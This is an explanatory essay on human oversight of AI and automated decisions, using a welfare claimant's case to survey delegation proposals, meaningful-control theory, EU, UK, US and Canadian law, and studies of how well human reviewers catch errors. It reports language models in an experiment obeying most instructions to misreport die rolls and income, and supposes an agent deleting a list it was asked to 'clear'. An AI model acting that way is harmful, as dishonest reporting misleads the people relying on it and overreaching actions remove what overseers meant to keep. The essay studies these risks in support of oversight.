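Checking gets harder when A delegates to B and B to C, because A may have no contract with C and may be unable to see its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and sign a report on it. A then checks B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. These checks follow the same links between agents as the claims for compensation. This works only if B is good at checking, so they suggest that a trusted outside body certify B's methods. Without certification, A may receive signed reports from agents that never checked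 the work.

They also consider when an agent should carry out an instruction and when it should ask. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. According to Tomašev and colleagues, an AI model's zone currently depends on its safety training and system instructions, so it goes along with any request that breaks no firm rule. In a long chain of agents, each may pass on a small misunderstanding because it had no reason to refuse. Marta's caseworker might ask an agent to "clear" the March mismatches, meaning resolve them, and the agent might delete the list, which no safety rule forbids. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents learn to question a permitted request when its meaning or context is unclear. But people who get too many questions start approving everything, so an agent should ask more often only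 as the stakes and uncertainty rise.

This is a design proposal, and much of the technology it needs did not exist when it was published. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A, a protocol through which agents hand each other work, accepted a task as finished once the agent marked it finished. Another protocol, AP2, lets a person sign a mandate that caps an agent's spending, but it could not check whether the agent did the work well. Thorough checks also cost money. For trivial tasks they cost more than they are worth, and for serious ones poorer users might go without them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a minimum standard for everyone and compulsory checks in areas such as financial transactions and health data.

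### An agent that buys supplies

Suppose a small clinic has an agent that reorders supplies. The manager has signed a mandate for up to $500 an order and $3,000 a month. Two orders come up in the same week:

| Property | Paper towels | Sterile dressings |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low; staff can manage without them | High; the clinic can't treat wounds without them |
| Reversibility | The shop takes back unopened packs | The supplier accepts no returns |
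| Verifiability | A receptionist counts the packs | Counting is easy, but confirming sterility takes a certificate and a batch number |
| Speed | A week's delay does no harm | Stock will run out on Monday |

The agent can buy the towels on its own, and the manager can review the month's spending later. Buying the dressings is a harder decision. On Friday night the usual supplier cancels. Another supplier has one batch left for $480 and will hold it for fifteen minutes, but the manager isn't answering the phone. The stakes are high and the dressings can't be returned, which are both reasons to ask first, but waiting for an answer would probably mean losing the batch.

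A rule that sends every high-stakes decision to a person would make the agent wait, and waiting can also do harm. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the clinic loses $480, but if it waits, the clinic may have to turn away ten patients on Monday. The calculation should include the harm of doing nothing, which tiered schemes are apt to leave out because they sort decisions by how bad a wrong action would be.

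The clinic can remove most of the conflict by dividing the job, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Buying the dressings is urgent and irreversible, but it risks only money, and the mandate limits how much. Using them on a wound could hurt someone, but a nurse has time to check the certificate before Monday. So the manager could decide in advance that the agent may buy a short list of essential items without a right of return, from suppliers whose certificates staff can check, and that a nurse must check the certificate before anyone uses them. If the missing item were a drug that a patient needed within the hour, there would be no time for a check between buying and using it, and the clinic would need a person on call.

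### Control over the wrong output

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, objects that supervision comes too late if people have already given the machine the wrong decision to make. Suppose a security camera labels a man "suspicious" and a guard reviews the alert. The guard can overrule the label, but the software has already applied its own criteria for what makes a person suspicious, and nobody can inspect them. Robbins would let the software report that the man is alone and loitering but leave the guard to judge what that means, because he thinks machines should describe situations and leave evaluating them to people.

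Defenders of meaningful human control can accept much of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". People could discover that the wolf program was relying on snow because they could see which animals were wolves. There is no independent fact to check the label "suspicious" against, so an opaque system that applies it would fail the tracking condition anyway. If people can inspect a system's grounds and have approved them, defenders of control could still let it apply the word, while Robbins would want a person to do so. He has a good point, though, that institutions tend to buy the software first and then ask who should supervise it, by which time somebody else has settled what it will report.

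### When human reasons leave the answer open

Tracking depends on human reasons settling on an answer that a system could follow. Kozlovski objects that in some choices they don't, as in Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. He examines three proposals for making tracking work and finds the same problem in each.

The first would have systems track only good reasons, not whatever motivates the user. But it is unclear whether a self-driving car should refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino, and good reasons can conflict without either outweighing the other. The second limits the situations in which the system operates, but the same conflicts can arise within those limits. The third ranks reasons from immediate ones, such as what the driver is doing with the wheel, to more distant ones, such as the driver's general wish to stay safe. The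 more distant reason takes priority, so the car takes over to prevent a crash. A fixed ranking always produces an answer, even when the reasons don't support it.

Marta's agency has the problem too. Its caseworkers could start with the files that have the most public money at stake, or with those of the families closest to losing their homes. There are good reasons for both. The software will put the files in some order regardless, and staff may assume that order is the correct one.

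A sensible reply is that people should settle such questions themselves and have the software follow their decisions. Officials could decide to put families at risk of eviction first, publish the decision and answer for it. That would give the software something definite to track. This handles conflicts that the officials foresee. For the rest, the software would have to detect that the reasons it was given don't settle the case and pass it to a person, and a program that scores every file has no obvious way of doing that. Kozlovski leaves possible solutions to later research. His argument means that people have to make more of the value choices in advance than the phrase "responsive to human reasons" suggests, but it doesn't refute the case for delegation under control.

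### Someone to take the blame

An institution can most easily close a responsibility gap on paper by naming someone as responsible. Researchers call this overseer, who has little control over the system but takes the blame when it fails, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a test driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. People asked whether the driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators who had allowed the car on public roads should be held responsible for her death.

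Supporters of meaningful human control reply that naming an overseer doesn't satisfy their conditions. Kozlovski explains that declaring the test driver responsible would not achieve tracing. The driver would need suitable training, and the car would have to be built so that a person could really intervene. Many arrangements that institutions call human control would fail this standard. Suppose Marta's caseworker has to approve or refuse 300 proposed suspensions in a seven-hour day. That leaves 84 seconds for each, which isn't enough time to phone Marta. If the decision turns out to be wrong, responsibility traces back to whoever set the quota.

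The reply is right, but it makes the view much more demanding to put into practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could take it over and whether staff could switch it off at once. They concede that we can't assume commanders will manage this just because official procedures require it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making overseers write down their reasons in uncertain cases, and giving people some routine work that AI could do, so that they keep the skill to judge it. Both measures use up time that the institution hoped to save. Experiments would have to show whether reviewers with enough time catch errors, but an institution that isn't willing to give them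 that time can't claim to have human control.

### Marta's payment under human control

None of the three schemes would let the software stop Marta's payment by itself. On Kandikatla and Radeljić's scale, the software's influence and the consequences are both high. Liu and Xu don't discuss welfare, but losing a home surely counts as a high risk. Tomašev and colleagues would require a person's approval for a critical decision that is hard to undo. No emergency justifies skipping that approval, since the agency can recover an overpayment later, and checking is easy because Marta has pay slips.

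The theory behind the schemes is less strict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could regard even automatic suspension as under meaningful human control if the software reliably recognised employers' errors, and an official understood its weaknesses and accepted responsibility for its effects. This view differs here from the belief that Marta is owed a human decision whatever the machine can do.

The agency can also change the decision so that mistakes do less damage, as engineers do when they give self-driving cars their own lane. It could let the software write to Marta and start a four-week countdown while her payments continue. She could stop the countdown by sending her pay slips or just telephoning. If the software made a mistake, the agency would usually lose a month's overpayment and Marta would have to make a phone call. If she didn't reply, a caseworker with time to investigate would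 decide, because the letter may have got lost or she may be in hospital.

One senior official should be responsible for the cut-off and have the power to switch the software off. Before the software runs, the agency should ask that official which kinds of file it gets wrong. If the official doesn't know that the software may read two months' pay as one month's, the agency isn't ready to let it start the countdown.

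## How law divides decisions between people and machines

Whether Marta's agency may run any of its three versions depends partly on where she lives. Legislators have banned some uses of AI and reserved some decisions for people. In other cases they have allowed automation but given affected people rights against it, or given organisations stricter duties as the possible harm grows. Many disputes about these laws are over whether a decision that involves both a computer and a person counts as automated.

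### Forbidden uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, bans certain practices. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use AI to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. These bans apply however accurate the system is, so they reflect the view that an institution may have no right to decide in a certain way, even if it decides well.

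The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only if a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. If Marta's agency cut her benefit because of a score built from her neighbours' complaints about noise, it would probably break this rule. A score built from her wage records would be much less likely to break it, because wages determine how much benefit she should get.

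Article 5 also forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime, if the prediction rests *solely* on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, for instance to predict their reliability or finances. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this wording leaves many crime-prediction systems lawful. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Where benefit fraud is a crime, software that rated every claimant's honesty from age and family background could fall under the ban. Marta's agency starts from a mismatch in her tax records, and it could argue that the mismatch is an objective, verifiable fact of this kind.

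The EU's bans began to apply in February 2025. A year later, regulators had announced no enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which describes the power to enforce them as scattered among many authorities. The EU has since added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, due to apply from 2 December 2026. A narrower Texas law, in force since January 2026, forbids government bodies from using AI for social scoring.

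### Decisions reserved for people

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity, and it may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether the treatment is necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

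The law partly reflects the case for keeping some decisions human, since it requires a professional whatever the software's error rate. But the duty to consider the individual patient can also make decisions more accurate, because a model trained on average recovery times may miss a complication that keeps one patient in hospital. The law prohibits the software from denying, delaying or changing care, but this prohibition doesn't cover approvals. Insurers can therefore automate approvals more freely, much as Marta's agency could let software continue payments but not stop them.

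Illinois went further with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, and for supporting ones such as keeping notes, as long as they remain fully responsible. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients in a therapeutic way, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

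Of these laws, this one comes closest to Joseph Weizenbaum's position, because it keeps machines out of the conversation as well as the final choice. It also has the weakness that critics found in his argument. A person who can't afford a therapist may get no help, and the law rules out a chatbot whether or not it would have been better than nothing. The rule on treatment plans is looser than the rule on conversation. The law doesn't specify what a review must involve, so a therapist who skims a plan and approves it has arguably complied.

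### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions include refusing someone a loan, but not recommending a film. The rule covers simple programs as well as AI, so it would apply to Marta's agency even if the software only compared two wage figures.

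An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

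Marta's agency could hardly rely on consent, because a family that needs the money can't freely refuse. The agency would need a law that authorises automatic suspension and protects claimants. Article 22 is based on the idea that people can object to being judged by a machine alone, but its exceptions are closer to the case for delegation under human control, because they let software decide first and bring in a person if somebody complains.

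A claimant can only contest a decision she understands. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to these decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what that requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. Marta, for example, could be told that the software compared one month's declared wages with her employer's filing, and that she would have kept her payment if the filing had been half as large.

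### When a score is already a decision

Many organisations buy a score from one company and leave the final choice to their own staff. If only that last step counts as the decision, Article 22 rarely applies to the company that calculates the score. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused credit to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

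The Court checked three conditions:

1. There had to be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision had to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, and it was a form of profiling.
3. The decision had to affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

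The Court concluded that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on its score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have to.

The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a customer must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another also checks their payslips and accepts 40. The score sent to the first bank is almost certainly a decision, but the same score sent to the second may not be. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. To be safe, an agency has to either treat every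 score as a decision or study how its customers use its scores.

Marta's agency couldn't avoid the problem by buying its risk score from a private company. If caseworkers stopped nearly every payment that the company rated as risky, then under the reasoning in *SCHUFA* the company might itself be making automated decisions about claimants. But the ruling doesn't forbid every influential score, and the company could still rely on one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, though it expressed serious doubts about that law.

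### Britain and the EU reconsider the rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions. They need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and they must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

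If Marta lived in Britain, data protection law would therefore restrict the automatic version less. The agency would still need a power to suspend benefits, but it could stop her payment first and offer her a human review afterwards. People who want the better decider to decide will like this rule best of these, because it lets an organisation automate without first showing why it must. The safeguards, which come from the case for human control, help Marta less than a review beforehand would, since her rent may be due before anyone reads her objection.

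The British act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may make regulations stating that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement, which could close or create loopholes.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. Under its draft, a company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council, which represents the member states, seemed reluctant. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council's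 *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The proposed changes to data protection law have not been enacted, so the original Article 22 still applies.

### California's rules for businesses

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" for businesses covered by the state's privacy law. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the main duties for these systems.

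The rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the output. One of the exceptions to the opt-out applies if the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, so a rejected borrower may be able to appeal but not opt out. The rules would not cover Marta's agency, because they govern businesses and not public bodies.

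The regulator narrowed its rules by changing a verb. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, including by supplying a key factor in it. The final version covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. For example, a landlord might get a tenant score from a computer, read the applicant's references and then decide. If the score was a key factor, the earlier draft would have covered the landlord's use of it. The final rules do not, provided the landlord actually reviews the application.

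Other states have chosen other thresholds. Colorado's legislature passed an act in 2024 covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, then postponed it in 2025. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. The law applies whether or not a person makes the final choice, because discrimination triggers it.

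### Duties that grow with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result before they start using an automated decision system. The answers place the system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be, from level I (brief and reversible) to level IV (irreversible).

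The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Higher levels also bring stricter duties, such as more thorough outside review. This follows the case for delegation under human control and fixes the point at which the department must keep the decision. A federal agency could let software correct an address on its own, but a system that could cause a family to lose its home would probably belong at level III or above.

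The questionnaire also gives credit for safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk may deduct 15% from its impact score. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system that scored 55% would fall to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Consulting experts and documenting data don't make an eviction easier to reverse, although it makes sense to reward such precautions.

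The EU AI Act also scales duties to risk, but mainly through a list of "high-risk" uses. According to *Essential Services*, a page of European Commission guidance, the list includes systems that authorities use to decide whether to grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list, which also includes credit scoring, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission says software that only suggests which office should assess an application falls outside the benefits category because it doesn't evaluate the applicant.

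The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exemption from high-risk status for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A company may claim it if, for example, its system performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Marta's agency might argue that ranking files is only preparation, since caseworkers make the decisions. That argument fails if the software estimates from her records whether she hid income, because the estimate is profiling.

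Companies first judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, so they can be tempted to claim it too often. They must document their reasons, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended act still requires them to register exempted systems in an EU database. Registration gives regulators a list of these systems, but they still have to check whether the systems qualify.

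### What the AI Act requires of overseers

High-risk systems need human oversight in proportion to their risks, their autonomy and the setting in which people use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
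- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so that provision alone doesn't rule out the automatic version of Marta's agency, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the double check disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can do some of the most harm.

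The article puts most of these duties on the company that makes the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the resulting division of responsibility between makers and users as asymmetric. A developer can warn that caseworkers tend to trust the score too much and design the screen so that they see the wage records first, but it can't stop the agency from giving each caseworker 300 files a day. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unless regulators read "support" to include enough time, overseers could have formal powers that they don't have time to use.

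None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI part of the omnibus, postponed them. Signed on 8 July, it moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reason is that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

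Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. Companies that find the duties excessive will still face them, and claimants must wait another 16 months for protection. Some may wait longer, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if they change substantially, as the law firm Cobalt notes. But the original act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, so an agency couldn't avoid the duties indefinitely by keeping its system unchanged.

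### A reviewer on paper

The wording of these thresholds gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process without giving that person much to do. Suppose a lender's software rejects 500 applications a day and the lender wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions. It could pay an employee to click "confirm" on each one. Whether this works depends on the law:

| Law | What brings a decision under the rule | Effect of a reviewer who only clicks |
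|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It is based "solely" on automated processing | None, if the reviewer has no real influence |
| UK act of 2025 | It has no "meaningful" human involvement | None, unless ministers define such a review as meaningful |
| California's business rules | Technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | None, because the reviewer must analyse the case |
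| EU AI Act, high-risk list | The use is on the list, and no exemption applies | None, if the system profiles people |
| Canada's directive | Technology assists or replaces an official's judgement | None, because assistance is enough |

None of these laws, as written, lets an organisation avoid its rules on automated decisions by having a person simply approve the output. European data protection authorities stated in guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR that an organisation can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. California's rules are the most specific. They require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

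In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

The drivers had to go to court to establish that. A rejected borrower sees only a letter with an employee's name on it and cannot easily learn that the employee spent four seconds on the file. A real review can also leave people with fewer rights, because Article 22 no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved. In the approval version, a conscientious caseworker would take Marta's case outside that article, so Marta could not use it to demand a second look and would have to rely on the ordinary rules for appealing official decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this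 gap by giving people a right to an explanation of significant decisions made "on the basis of" a listed high-risk system's output, whether or not a person was involved.

Regulators could ask organisations for evidence of what their reviewers do. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises companies to record and analyse the cases in which staff override a system. But if reviewers change 1 decision in 1,000, they may be approving decisions without checking them, or the software may nearly always be right. A regulator could find out which by having the organisation slip in some files with known errors, such as two months' wages entered as one, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

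## Whether human reviewers correct automated decisions

Legislators who require a human reviewer usually assume that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. The case for delegation under human control depends on the same assumption, because a caseworker who can't tell a justified suspension from a mistaken one has very little control. Most supporters of human oversight expect reviewers to protect Marta from errors, so their position would be weaker if reviewers often missed them. The exception is people who think she is owed a human decision regardless of its accuracy.

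### What policies ask of reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other official documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on a person to correct the algorithm, which Green argues people are mostly unable to do.

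Automation bias leads to omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where someone follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence. London police officers who used live face recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

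The usual ways to improve human review did little in the studies Green collected. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

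Green's second objection is that reviewers who can't correct a bad system still make it look safe and take the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm.

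Green reviewed other people's studies, some from the 1990s, so the article doesn't show how often human review fails with current systems. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the family screening tool's errors.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the approval version of Marta's agency.

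The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23). An organisation free to choose would therefore, on average, have done better by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better.

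The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
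| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. That would explain the results in the table, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They also found performance losses in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

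Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI helped people about as much as before (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The comparison with the better of the two used only 171 results. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples. Because peer review takes time, few of the experiments can have used the models of late 2026.

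If the pattern holds, it is a problem for supporters of oversight, because as systems improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people made a good system's results worse. But where the law forbids a system to decide alone, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and people usually do better with it.

### When a second look raises the error rate

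Some arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can do harm. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, so 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer who overturns a wrong decision corrects it, and one who overturns a right decision creates a new error. Two reviewers each catch 60% of the software's mistakes, but one is more careful with the decisions that were right:

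| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors at the end | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| Careful | 300 | 190 (2% of 9,500) | 390 | 3.9% |
| Hasty | 300 | 475 (5% of 9,500) | 675 | 6.75% |

In general, if the software's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions, the final error rate is

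*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if *f* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the limit is about 3.2%. The limit gets stricter as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the hasty reviewer would cut the error rate to 12%.

Measured rates can be far worse than these. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates overturned every decision they doubted, they would raise a 5% error rate to 12.3%.

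The experts in that study flagged problems, though, but often left their own ratings unchanged. Flags are still useful if somebody follows them up. In the example, such reviewers would flag 1,170 decisions, of which 220 would be wrong. That is nearly one in five, compared with one in twenty before the review, so a second, slower check could focus on far fewer decisions.

Weighting the errors can reverse the result. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are proposals to stop a benefit, and the agency again treats a wrongful stop as nine times as bad as a wrongful payment. Without review, the 500 wrongful stops cause 500 × 9 = 4,500 units of harm. The hasty reviewer leaves 200 wrongful stops and adds 475 wrongful payments, which cause 200 × 9 + 475 = 2,275 units. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 500 to 675 but nearly halves the harm. Marta's agency could have a good reason to let caseworkers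 cancel suspensions freely, even if they are not very good at spotting the mistaken ones.

### Recruiters, lenders and a biased adviser

Reviewers also have preferences, which the calculation leaves out by treating their mistakes as random. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied these preferences in an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

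The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which of each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more when the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more of the loan.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

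The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by always following either system, and going against the advice as they did failed to prevent discrimination.

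The payment scheme rewarded the professionals for picking productive applicants and paid them nothing for fairness, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if preventing discrimination had been their job. But many workplaces have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

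In a University of Washington experiment, participants who chose three of five candidates to interview tended to reproduce the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Cheating through a machine

People who instruct a machine, rather than check it, may use it to do something they wouldn't do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by falsely reporting sixes.

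In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, with one of three ways to instruct it:

| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, following explicit rules for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

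A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out what they want. Similarly, an official can set fraud software to recover as much money as possible without having to order anyone to stop an innocent family's benefit.

Other studies in the paper compared how people and language models carried out written instructions. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of orders to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60% of such orders in a game about tax and about 95% in the die game. The most effective way to stop the models was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to each user's instructions, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every task.

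The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so their obedience rates are out of date. The results on how people give instructions don't depend on those models, but they come from a game played for cents, and the effect depends heavily on the kind of instruction. When participants wrote ordinary sentences in the die game, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. In the tax game, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%.

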